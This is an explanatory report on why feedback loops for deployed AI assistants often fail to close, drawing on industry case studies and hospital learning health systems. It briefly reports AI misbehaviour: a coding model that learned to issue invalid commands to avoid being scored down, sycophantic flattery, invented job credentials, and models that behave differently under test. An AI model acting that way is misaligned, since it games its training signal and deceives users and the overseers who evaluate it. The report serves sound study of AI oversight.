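# Why post-deployment feedback loops for AI assistants often never close

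## What is a post-deployment feedback loop, and when is it closed?

A post-deployment feedback loop is the process of observing something in real use of an AI assistant, changing the assistant in response, and checking that the change worked. Assistants are programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks in conversation. The companies that run them can see a great deal of that use through conversations, ratings and complaints. Using these records to improve the product is harder, as hospitals have found in nearly two decades of building what they call learning health systems. With assistants, part of the difficulty is technical, because the fault often lies in a trained model, which developers can't fix by correcting a faulty line as they would in ordinary software.

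### How an assistant is trained, and why it then stays the same

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the network predicts the next word in a vast body of text well. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps for ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

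A common source of those scores is a reward model, a second model that developers train to score responses, often by showing it pairs of answers and which one a person preferred. Developers use it because people could never grade every practice answer. If the reward model scores a bad habit highly, the assistant learns that habit.

The company then tests the finished candidate for ability and safety, and staff try it out by hand. Next, it runs an A/B test, in which it randomly gives some users the new version, leaves others on the old one, and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because users are assigned at random, the company can attribute a clear difference between the groups to the version they used. If the results look good, the company releases the new version to everyone.

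After deployment, a model's weights normally do not change, so the model learns nothing from its conversations with users. According to Anthropic's developer page *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name refers to one fixed snapshot, and an updated version is released under a new name. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of servers were all loading the same file and that the file never changes. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the reply on his blog. Providers update their models centrally, at intervals of weeks to months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

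*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives three decent reasons for this: the cost of training, the need for a new safety evaluation after every update, and catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites old behaviour. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) notes that this forgetting gets worse the further an update moves the model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the loss of certification as the most serious problem. Every benchmark report, security review and outside sign-off refers to one exact set of weights, so a company that changes the weights is running a model that nobody has yet checked. Keeping the weights fixed keeps those checks valid but makes the assistant slow to correct.

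A company can choose to break with the practice. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, retrains its coding model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must still pass a set of tests before release.

### Six stages, and one complaint that passes through them

In a hypothetical case, a man asks an assistant to tighten a job application. The assistant returns a crisper letter but adds a false claim that he has a forklift licence. He clicks thumbs-down and types, "I don't have a forklift licence." His complaint has to get through six stages to improve the assistant.

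1. Capture. The company's systems keep the rating, the comment and the conversation. A thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement by the user. Had he only typed "take out the licence", the company could still have inferred his judgement from what he did next, which makes it implicit feedback. (Microsoft's design guidelines for AI products draw the same line, between what users provide on purpose and what a system gathers from their actions.) If he quietly deletes the sentence in his word processor, there is nothing to capture.
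2. Detection. An analyst, or an AI judge (a language model that the company has asked to find faults in conversations), notices that some 300 other applications also contain invented qualifications.
3. Diagnosis. Engineers look for the cause. They find that the reward model gives higher scores to letters with concrete credentials and has no means of telling whether the credentials are real.
4. Decision. Somebody with the authority to do so rules that the fault is worth fixing now, ahead of other work, and accepts that the letters may become a little duller.
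5. Change. Engineers instruct the assistant to use only facts that the user has supplied, and they correct the reward model before the next training run.
6. Verification. The company counts invented qualifications in applications written after the change. The rate has dropped from four letters in a hundred to one.

A real case involving a mostly comic fault went through much the same stages. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked for verbal tics and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT since the model's launch, but they did not find this alarming and left it. Mentions of goblins and similar creatures rose after GPT-5.4, and a second analysis showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The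 cause was a reward signal meant to encourage that personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March, and the number of mentions in production traffic (conversations between real users and the deployed assistant) fell.

But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and mentions of goblins rose again in that model. OpenAI resorted to a written instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming tool. So even a well-run loop can close for one model while the next is already being trained with the same fault.

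Diagnosis can be harder than the invented case suggests. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers questions from NVIDIA employees and received 495 thumbs-down ratings in three months. One rating came from a question about how many vacation days employees in Canada get, which the system had sent to the component that handles public holidays instead of the one that handles company policy. Such routing errors explained 26 of the 495 ratings, and faulty rewording of the question explained roughly another 3%. The team set out to fix these two causes, which together accounted for fewer than one in ten complaints.

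The decision stage can be missing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops on the subject held in 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. One participant found it unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly.

### Correcting the assistant, or watching it

The forklift case is a correction loop, which ends in a change to the assistant. A monitoring loop ends in detection and response. The response may be an alert, a human review, an intervention in the conversation or a new test. For job applications, a monitor might compare each finished letter with what the user typed and warn the user about any credential that appears only in the letter. The model would still invent licences, but fewer would reach an employer. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age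 of AI* (2025) describes a working example with more at stake, a router that detects signs of acute distress in a conversation and sends those parts to a different model.

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement after deployment. In this sense, a company can monitor its assistant for years without having a monitoring loop, because measuring alone doesn't oblige anyone to respond.

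A correction can take several forms, the fastest of which is an edit to the system prompt, the written instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company revises these instructions from time to time to improve Claude's responses in its own apps, and that the revisions do not reach customers who call the model from their own software. Prompt edits suit faults that one sentence can fix. Claude 4.6 tended to deny that Donald Trump was president, as Willison observed, so Anthropic stated the fact in the prompt and removed the line once version 4.7 had learned it in training. But a quick edit can also introduce new faults. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company told its programming assistant in April 2026 to keep its messages short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown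 no harm. A broader set of tests, run after the instruction went live, revealed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

The next fastest fix is a filter, a separate program that blocks or diverts certain requests or answers without changing the model. Adjusting an existing filter is quick, but building a new one takes longer because somebody has to check how often it blocks harmless conversations. A rollback restores the previous version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025. A rollback works only if the previous version lacked the fault, and it also discards any improvements in the newer version. Retraining is normally the slowest by far, and it is the only one of the four that changes what a model is inclined to do.

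Many assistants keep notes about individual users, and the man's assistant might record that he has no forklift licence. His next letter would then be accurate, but the assistant could still wrongly credit another applicant with a licence. The note fixes the problem only for him, so it does not complete a correction loop, even if he is satisfied.

The distinction is less clear when many users share one memory. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such a system, had a model write a short rule after each simulated conversation with a bank customer, without changing its weights. Any connected assistant could look up these rules later. The model's success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline when the feedback showed only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after each failure. Such shared rules would count as a change for all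 users, made without retraining. However, the experiment supplied perfectly reliable feedback, which a bank's real customers would not.

### What counts as closed

A feedback loop is closed when an observed problem has led to a change and someone has measured the effect of that change in later use. This definition excludes some repairs that worked but that nobody measured. A looser definition would count almost everything companies already do with their data as a closed loop.

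Storing conversations only captures feedback, and a dashboard that shows thumbs-down ratings rising may at most detect a problem. Retraining on logs seems closer to closing the loop because it changes the model, but it can leave the original fault in place or add a new one. For example, Cursor's engineers at first discarded any training example in which the model had issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail a task, because discarded examples could not lower its score. The engineers had to find that fault and then count invalid commands as failures. Cursor also tests new versions in use, and in one A/B test dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. That is decent evidence that the model improved overall, but it doesn't show whether any particular complaint was fixed.

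A good result on a test set does not show that the loop has closed either. Shukla and colleagues call their NVIDIA system closed-loop, but they measured its 3.7% improvement in rewording questions on synthetic examples generated from past failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how much results in testing and use can differ for the same update. On a set of deliberately hard conversations about mental health, the share of answers that met the company's standard rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by almost nine tenths. In production traffic, they fell by an estimated 65%. Only the production result is evidence that the loop closed, and it relies on OpenAI's own measurement and standard. It is also harder to measure, since only about one message in 10,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

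A six-stage feedback loop can lose most problems even when each stage catches most of them. Suppose each stage independently passes on 80% of the real problems that reach it. Only about 26% (0.8⁶) would get through all six. Making one stage perfect, for example by capturing every complaint, would raise the total only to 33%. To fix 80% of problems, a company would need every stage to work about 96% of the time. These figures are illustrative. Real stages differ from one another and are unlikely to be independent, since an obvious fault is easier to detect and diagnose, and its fix is easier to get approved. If the same fifth of problems, the subtle ones, failed at every stage, the other 80% would still get through.

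### Why testing before release cannot do the job

Rao and colleagues give several reasons why testing before deployment can't catch every problem: developers test in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and real users do things that no tester thought of. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests, according to the International AI Safety Report, as reported in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The ways people use an assistant also change. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than it had seen a year earlier.

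Ordinary bugs also get past pre-release checks. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every following turn, so the assistant became forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Users reported the problem, but their reports were at first hard to tell from the usual complaints, and Anthropic fixed the bug fifteen days after shipping the change.

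OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces the method that makes the best case for prediction. Researchers take past conversations, have the unreleased model write the replies, and count the instances of misbehaviour. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models classify these replays as tests about as rarely as they do real conversations, and less often than they do conventional tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers used roughly 1.3 million conversations. The method is a real advance on hand-written tests, but it still depends on the post-deployment feedback loop. The conversations come from earlier deployments, so they cannot include whatever people will first try with the new model. To check their forecasts for GPT-5.4,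 the researchers also had to fix them before the release and then measure how the model behaved with real users.

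## How often do these loops close, and how would anyone know?

Testing the claim that post-deployment feedback loops often never close would require counting both the problems companies found and the ones they fixed. Accounts of single repairs cover only the fixes. Surveys of US hospitals come closest to measuring the share of problems that get fixed. For companies that build assistants, most of the evidence is about what practitioners find difficult and how much developers disclose.

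### What a closure rate would have to include

Suppose a developer confirms 200 problems in a year. It changes the assistant in response to 120 of them and measures the effect in production traffic for 50 of those. The developer can truthfully say it has acted on 60% of its confirmed problems, but only 25% of the loops have closed. If 10 of those 50 problems return in the next model, the share that has stayed closed drops to 20%. A published fix rate therefore means little unless the developer explains what it counts as a fix.

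A developer can just as easily make its time to fix look better than it is. If it averages only the problems it has fixed, the figure improves whenever it gives up on a hard one. The calculation has to include open problems, with each one's age so far as its minimum time to fix. It is also hard to prove that a problem will never be fixed, since engineers may still fix one that has been open for a year. A model's retirement is a natural deadline, because nobody will correct that model afterwards.

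Speed also depends on the kind of fix. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that deployed models must be corrected on timelines too short for full retraining. A fast repair will therefore often be a prompt edit or a filter, so a developer should count recurrences as well as fixes. A fix rate alone would count ChatGPT's goblins as a success, even though they returned with GPT-5.5.

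Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, recommend much the same measures: whether the original problem went away, how long recovery took, and whether the problem came back. They also recommend counting inappropriate responses and unintended effects elsewhere in the system. Counting unintended effects would have caught the drop in performance after Anthropic told its programming assistant to keep its messages short.

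Even complete figures could mislead. Because the denominator counts only confirmed problems, a developer can raise its closure rate by confirming fewer of them. A hundred trivial repairs can also hide one serious failure. Any closure rate would need to be published with the number of reports received and some grading of problems by severity.

### Where practitioners see the process stall

Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' accounts at three online workshops run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in April and May 2025. One was for 33 experts from federal agencies, one was for 26 invited outside experts, and a larger one drew 157 people. Participants came from more than ten federal agencies and included about 200 outside experts. The three attendance figures add up to 216, although the published total is over 250. Staff took notes instead of recording, and two reviewers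 sorted the statements by theme. Reviewers also sorted excerpts from 87 papers, a collection that began with 23 and grew through citations and attendees' suggestions.

The result is six categories of monitoring: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service runs steadily), human factors (how people and the system interact), security (exposure to attack and misuse), compliance (adherence to laws and rules), and large-scale impacts (wider effects on people). Many of the faults that users of assistants complain about belong under human factors, where Rao and colleagues place sycophancy. This category took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature and produced the widest range of difficulties, which may mean that researchers have neglected it.

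Across all six categories, attendees described a lack of trusted standards, poor visibility into models and into other organizations' data, rapid change, weak incentives, and shortages of money and expertise. They also wanted to know who is responsible for fixing incidents, and one asked, according to the notes, who could act on anything that was found.

A study like this can establish that an obstacle exists and that experienced people take it seriously, but not how common it is. People who choose to attend a workshop on monitoring are unlikely to be typical, one talkative attendee can supply many statements, and nobody compared the statements with company records. About 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, compared with about 24 from compute providers and model hosts.

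The questions also focused more on problems than on successes. The organizers asked the two smaller groups what organizations monitor today, and otherwise asked about open questions, gaps, barriers and concerns. They did not ask what monitoring had helped fix, so a company with an excellent record of fixing problems would have had little occasion to mention it.

Naveed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion more systematically. Their November 2026 review covers monitoring of machine-learning systems, from traditional predictive models to generative AI. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results, which gave 7,186 hits. Screening reduced these to 60 sources, and following references and citations added 34. Of the final 94, 37 are academic and 57 are gray literature, such as preprints, company blogs and the websites of monitoring tools. To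 qualify, a source had to describe monitoring that practitioners had built or used, or report evidence from real deployments, so benchmark results alone did not qualify.

The most commonly reported challenge was isolating root causes, which 31 sources mentioned. Thirty sources reported organizational and skill gaps, which include unclear responsibilities, teams working in isolation and missing expertise, but only 10 sources offered ways to reduce them. By contrast, more sources described ways to address drift (18) than reported it as a challenge (9). Drift is a change in the data, or in what the data predict, that can make a model less accurate.

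Software now does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the diagnosis. Automated responses are mainly output filters for generative AI and automatic retraining for older kinds of model. Both usually carry out a preset action, whatever caused the problem. If the literature is representative, loops stall more often after detection than before it.

But the review counted documents, not companies, so the third of sources that reported trouble identifying root causes doesn't mean that a third of loops fail at that step. A firm that sells monitoring tools also has an incentive to emphasize the problems its product addresses. The practitioner studies in the review are better evidence because their researchers interviewed 126 people and surveyed 720. But these studies mostly recorded difficulties, and a team can find diagnosis hard and still finish it.

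The review also found little testing of the tools themselves. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 9 evaluated it in live production. The vendor Sentry, for example, reports that more than 600 Anthropic engineers use its product and that incident resolution is 20–30% faster. The second figure does concern time to fix, but Naveed and colleagues cite it when discussing vendor claims made without evaluation. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites.

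### What developers disclose

A developer could show how often the loops close for its own products by publishing its figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that assistants run on. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. The four most opaque topics were training data, computing power, usage data and the impact of deployed models.

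That fall is partly due to a harder test, with 55 new indicators and stricter versions of some others. The harder test less easily explains why fewer companies cooperated. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. Anthropic was among those that did not, so the team compiled its entry from public documents. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a low score is largely a matter of choice, though companies that sell mainly to other businesses tend to disclose more than those with consumer products.

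One of the index's seven indicators on monitoring after deployment concerns feedback. A company satisfies it by disclosing a way for users to submit feedback and a summary of the main categories received. Other indicators cover security and misuse incidents, enforcement of usage rules, and whether the model has a public change log. None covers fix rates, so a company could score 100 without revealing what share of reported problems it had fixed, how long the repairs took or how many problems came back.

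Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Its guidance, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, gives examples of good disclosure, including how a provider uses the feedback it receives and what it did to remedy incidents. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya then tracked 13 providers against four broad practices, split into 19 processes.

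Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* rated the previous year's progress on sharing user feedback as "moderate", both among the leading providers and in the rest of the field. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on broader safety concerns. The ratings describe changes in disclosure, so a provider could improve its rating without fixing anything, or fix many problems without improving its rating.

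Public incident counts cannot show how often these loops close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented AI incidents are increasing, but growing use would raise the number even if companies were getting better at repairs. An attendee at the NIST workshops pointed out that press attention also distorts the counts.

The claim that feedback loops often never close is unproven for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Some loops do close. OpenAI, for example, checked both its mental-health update and its goblin fix in production traffic. But OpenAI chose to write about both cases, and they don't show how many other confirmed problems it left alone. Transparency scores don't show this either, since a developer that fixed 90% of its problems could receive the same score as one that fixed 10%. The evidence does support a narrower claim,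 that outsiders usually can't tell whether a given complaint led to anything.

### Hospitals, where somebody has counted

US hospitals have used predictive models for much longer than companies have run AI assistants. A typical model estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate or return to hospital soon after discharge. Such models are easier to check than an assistant because the patient either returns or does not. The usual check is a local evaluation, in which the hospital tests the model on its own patients. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* calls this essential for establishing that a model is safe and effective in a particular hospital.

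In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. The 44% figure does not necessarily mean that the other hospitals never checked for bias.

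A more detailed breakdown makes that interpretation doubtful. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, analysed the same survey for 2023 and 2024, separating hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only some.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that reported: | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
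| Checking all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checking at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Checking all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluating or monitoring at least some models after launch | not asked | 79% |
| Evaluating or monitoring all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |

Nong's percentages are close to ONC's "all or most" figures for 2023, so the hospitals that appear to have skipped the check probably include many that checked a few models. The share that checked all or most of their models also rose quickly, by 13 percentage points for bias in one year.

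In 2024, 58% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored all or most of their models after launch, and another 20% monitored some. Respondents at a further 18% didn't know, leaving about 3% that reported no monitoring. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models, an effective feedback loop seems unlikely, though a clinical department may be running one without their knowledge.

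Three quarters of the hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. The survey can't show whether this meant several layers of scrutiny or the unclear ownership that Naveed and colleagues found so often.

These data are good for this subject, but they have limits. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and although ONC weighted the answers to correct for this, hospitals with good practices to report may still have been more likely to respond. Nobody verified the answers. Most importantly, the questions covered only evaluation and monitoring, so a hospital that noticed a failing model and kept using it would count the same as one that replaced it within a week.

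The survey therefore gives an upper limit on how many hospitals have dependable loops. About four in ten could not report monitoring all or most of their models, and an unmonitored model gets corrected only if a doctor or nurse happens to notice the fault and complain. It is fair to say that hospitals often lack a dependable way to find problems in at least some of their models. How often they fix the problems they do find is unknown, as it is at OpenAI.

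### Companies that run someone else's model

In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. According to MedTech Dive's report on Nong's study, hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to evaluate their models locally, as were hospitals with more money and technical expertise. This may be because staff who can build a model can also test one, but a survey like this can't show that building a model causes better checking.

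Companies that build products on another firm's language model are in a similar position, and they and the model's developer each have only part of the evidence needed to diagnose a problem. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that developers do not know how their models are used unless the deploying company monitors that use and passes the information on. Workshop attendees had the opposite complaint, that they could not see what outside providers' applications did with their data.

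Businesses may lack even the basic records they need to monitor AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks in several steps. Partnership on AI found that the software frameworks companies use to build these agents do not consistently generate those records.

A deploying company can still close some loops alone. The NVIDIA team that traced complaints to faulty routing, for example, controlled the parts of the system that it needed to change. But if the fault is in the model's weights, the deploying company has to report it, and the developer has to confirm it, rank it against its other customers' problems and release a new version, which the deploying company must then adopt and test. In the earlier example of six stages that each pass on 80% of problems, adding two handovers of the same reliability would cut the share that gets through from 26% to 17%.

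That arithmetic is only illustrative, and hospital risk scores are an imperfect guide to chatbots. But hospitals are more closely regulated than most businesses and can eventually compare their models' predictions with patient outcomes, so the average company with a customer-service assistant probably doesn't monitor it more thoroughly than hospitals monitor their models. The claim that feedback loops "often never close" is probably truer of these companies than of frontier developers, which can at least change the model themselves. However, the claim is based on how the work is divided, not on a count of problems tracked from complaint to repair.

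## What have learning health systems found about turning routine data into better care?

Hospitals that check their predictive models against patient outcomes are doing a small part of what the US health policy analyst Lynn Etheredge proposed in 2007. Etheredge's proposal was that health care should learn rapidly from its routine records, as Platt, Raj and Wienroth (2020) recount in *An Analysis of the Learning Health System in Its First Decade*. Hospitals were starting to replace paper files with electronic ones, which researchers could search to find out what worked and for whom. Etheredge hoped this would get better value from health spending without drastic cuts.

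The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, took up the idea the same year. It defined a learning health system as one that aligns science, information technology, incentives and culture so that care keeps improving and treating patients produces new knowledge as a by-product. The usual route from research to the clinic is much slower. *Evaluating health organization readiness for implementing a learning health system* (Giroux, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 14% of research findings reach practice, after an average of 17 years.

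### From practice to data and back

Health researchers describe the process as a cycle with three phases. Geisinger, a large health system in Pennsylvania, applies it to missed appointments. Clinics record who turns up (practice to data), and analysts use those records to predict who is likely to miss their next appointment (data to knowledge). Staff then phone those patients beforehand (knowledge to practice), and the attendance that follows becomes data for the next round. Geisinger reports that no-show rates of up to 47% fell to 24% (Enticott, Johnson and Teede, 2021, *Learning health systems using data to drive healthcare improvement and impact*).

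*Learning health system for implementation, scale-up, and sustainment* (Lane, McCrabb and colleagues, 2026) combines 96 sets of guidance into a more detailed version with ten steps. Most of these steps have a counterpart in the six stages that a complaint about an AI assistant passes through, but they also include building the staff's capacity to make the change and piloting it before wider use. The last step is to decide whether to continue, adapt or stop.

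### Many papers, few working systems

Enticott and colleagues report that mentions of the term "learning health system" in peer-reviewed literature rose from ten in 2007 to over 1,000 in 2017. Working examples are much rarer. Giroux and colleagues note that systematic reviews had identified only 31 distinct systems, and Lane and colleagues still described fully operational ones as relatively rare in January 2026.

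The figure of 31 is not a complete count. Enticott and colleagues counted 23 systems. Nash, Bhimani and colleagues (2021), in *Learning health systems in primary care*, counted 21 that included family doctors or similar services, 18 of them in the United States. The lists overlap, so the counts can't be added together, and each depends on how a learning health system is defined. Nash and colleagues left out 16 data networks that mostly supported conventional research and had no direct route back into care, but included three systems still being planned. Hospitals also do this kind of work under many other names. Enticott and colleagues found only 11 of their 43 papers through database searches.

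Much of the literature describes what a learning health system should look like. *Charting progress in learning health systems* (Ellis, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 papers published between 2018 and 2023, of which 80 described a system that had been put into practice. Giroux and colleagues reviewed 90 publications, of which 53 were commentaries or accounts of experience. Both teams were looking for definitions and frameworks, so they were bound to find a lot of theory. Even so, Foy, Carder and colleagues (2025), who have been building a system themselves, were still asking in *What should a learning health system look like?* how health leaders could get beyond aspirations and rhetoric.

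### Do they improve care?

Enticott and colleagues screened 1,076 titles from 2014 to 2019 and kept the 43 papers that reported a measurable impact on care. Some of the improvements were large. In Ottawa, the median time from referral to first treatment for lung cancer fell from 92 days to 47. In a network of surgeons who compared their results, complications after operations fell from 17.7% to 9.6%.

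But the review included only systems that had changed something, so it can't show how often such systems work. Most of the papers also had no control group, which makes it hard to separate a programme's effect from other changes. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, for example, reported death rates of 8.8%, 9.3% and 7.9% in three successive years of a programme to improve sepsis treatment. After two years, the programme would have seemed to be failing.

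Enticott and colleagues rated the evidence medium or high for only five of the 23 systems, and even that count is generous. One of the five randomized trials in the review tested spironolactone, a heart drug. Northwestern University's system helped to find patients for the trial, which is useful, but the result is evidence about the drug rather than the system. In another trial, Kaiser Permanente sent patients with diabetes a message before their appointment asking what they most wanted to discuss. More of them prepared questions (72%, against 63% of patients who weren't sent the message), but blood sugar fell by similar amounts in both groups. A network of community health centres built its data infrastructure and agreed a research agenda but did not manage to put its findings into practice.

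Ellis, Sarkies and colleagues (2022), in *The Science of Learning Health Systems*, used broader criteria, including any study with data, whether or not it reported a benefit. They found 76 published between January 2016 and January 2021. They rated two as high-quality evidence, 15 as medium and 59 as low, on a standard scale that ranks randomized trials highest. Of the 53 studies of a particular programme, 16 measured how well the programme was introduced, and only one of those looked at whether it lasted.

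These reviews provide evidence that routine data have improved care in particular places, usually within one specialty, but they don't establish that turning a whole hospital into a learning health system improves care.

### Effort in the wrong places

McLachlan, Dube and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for analysing learning health systems*, asked whether people were removing the barriers that mattered most. They used 230 papers on learning health systems and 26 reviews of electronic health records to match each barrier with its proposed remedies and their expected benefits.

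Most of the effort went into reducing staff resistance. Hospitals trained people, involved them early and recruited enthusiastic colleagues to persuade the rest. The only benefit authors linked to this work was keeping staff, and none reported that it had reduced resistance. McLachlan and colleagues found no remedy aimed directly at the barriers in processes and objectives, where authors expected gains in patient safety. Privacy, security and data accuracy came up as a barrier in about 20 of the papers on learning health systems, but only two described progress on them as something that would help.

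This counts what authors chose to discuss, so it is a rough guide to what matters. Training may be necessary even if nobody can show a separate benefit from it. The more basic problem is that learning health systems inherit the faults of the records they use. Many hospitals kept separate systems for different wards or specialties and had no cheap way to combine them. Some US software was developed from billing programs and did not suit the way clinicians work.

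Clinicians can also have good reason to resist. Ellis and colleagues note that they often reject a computer's recommendation when a patient has several conditions at once, which the program may not properly account for. The studies they reviewed also mention shortages of money and staff, political pressure to adopt unproven technology, and too little guidance on how to turn a finding into a change. It helped when data were timely and clinicians understood and trusted them, when tools fitted into normal work, and when feedback did not punish people.

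### Showing doctors their own results

The simplest feedback loop in health care is to measure what a doctor does, show the doctor how it compares with a standard, and measure again. Health researchers call this audit and feedback. They have tested it in hundreds of randomized trials, so the evidence on it is far better than the evidence on whole learning health systems.

Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, published the latest version of its review *Audit and feedback* in 2026. It covers 292 trials found in searches up to June 2020. In 177 of them, the reviewers could compare clinicians who received feedback with clinicians who did not, on measures such as the share of patients who got the recommended prescription. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6 points, so in about a quarter of cases feedback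 made no difference or made things slightly worse.

The average effect, with larger trials given more weight, was 6.2 points. If doctors give the right treatment to 60 of every 100 patients, a feedback programme with the median effect would raise that to about 63, and one with the average effect would raise it to about 66. The average is higher partly because of the weighting, and probably also because a minority of programmes did very well, which raises an average more than a median. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

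Earlier versions of the review found larger effects. The median was 7 points in 2003, according to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, and 4.3 points in the version before the latest, according to *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions*. The figures are not strictly comparable, because for the latest version the reviewers extracted the data again and included every practice that a trial had targeted, so the decline doesn't prove that feedback is becoming less effective. But the number of trials has more than doubled since the previous version, from 140 to 292, and the typical result has not improved. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* had already criticized researchers, at the time of that previous version, for repeatedly confirming a small benefit without learning how to make it bigger.

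There are some clues about that. Feedback worked better when it:

- covered the individual's own work instead of the team's
- compared the person with top performers or a benchmark (comparison with the average of all colleagues made no clear difference)
- involved a respected colleague whom the person already knew
- allowed some discussion, instead of arriving only as a document or a lecture
- included a plan with specific advice on what to do

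Effects were also larger where performance started low, and where feedback came with other help such as training or reminders. Repeated feedback had smaller effects than one-time feedback, which surprised the reviewers. Most of these findings come from comparing trials that differed in many other ways, so they are suggestive at best. Trials that tested two kinds of feedback against each other do support comparing clinicians with their peers and helping them pick out the most urgent cases.

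Telling people about a problem seems to achieve little by itself. Most of the features that helped made it clearer who should deal with the problem and what to do next.

### A hospital that tested its own routines

NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, had a different problem. Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019) admit in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* that until recently it had no real idea whether its improvement programmes worked. In one year, it showed staff millions of automatic alerts, made about 19,000 phone calls to patients who had just gone home, and posted thousands of reminder letters. These and a few similar efforts cost over a million dollars.

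In January 2018, with money from a hospital trustee, they began running A/B tests on these routines. They completed ten in the first year, with a team of five that cost the hospital less than $350,000 a year.

The phone call test shows how little disruption this required. One hospital was just starting the calls and did not have enough staff to phone everyone, so the researchers removed all patients with even record numbers from the callers' list, which is close enough to a random choice. The callers carried on as normal and reached 54% of the patients with odd numbers. *Creating a learning health system through randomization* (Horwitz, 2020) reports that 11% of patients in each group were back in hospital within a month. Patients in the group due to receive calls were also no more likely to recommend the hospital.

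Horwitz and colleagues describe seven of the projects in detail, and five of them made no detectable difference.

| What the hospital tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Phone calls after patients went home | No difference in readmissions or patients' ratings |
| Letters about overdue preventive care | No difference in how much overdue care patients received |
| Community health workers for high-risk emergency patients | No difference in later emergency visits or admissions |
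| A redesigned alert asking nurses to order flu vaccinations | No difference in how often nurses accepted it |
| Messages and posters asking patients to complete a survey | No difference in completion |
| Three new versions of an alert about patients who smoke | The version that mentioned billing did best |
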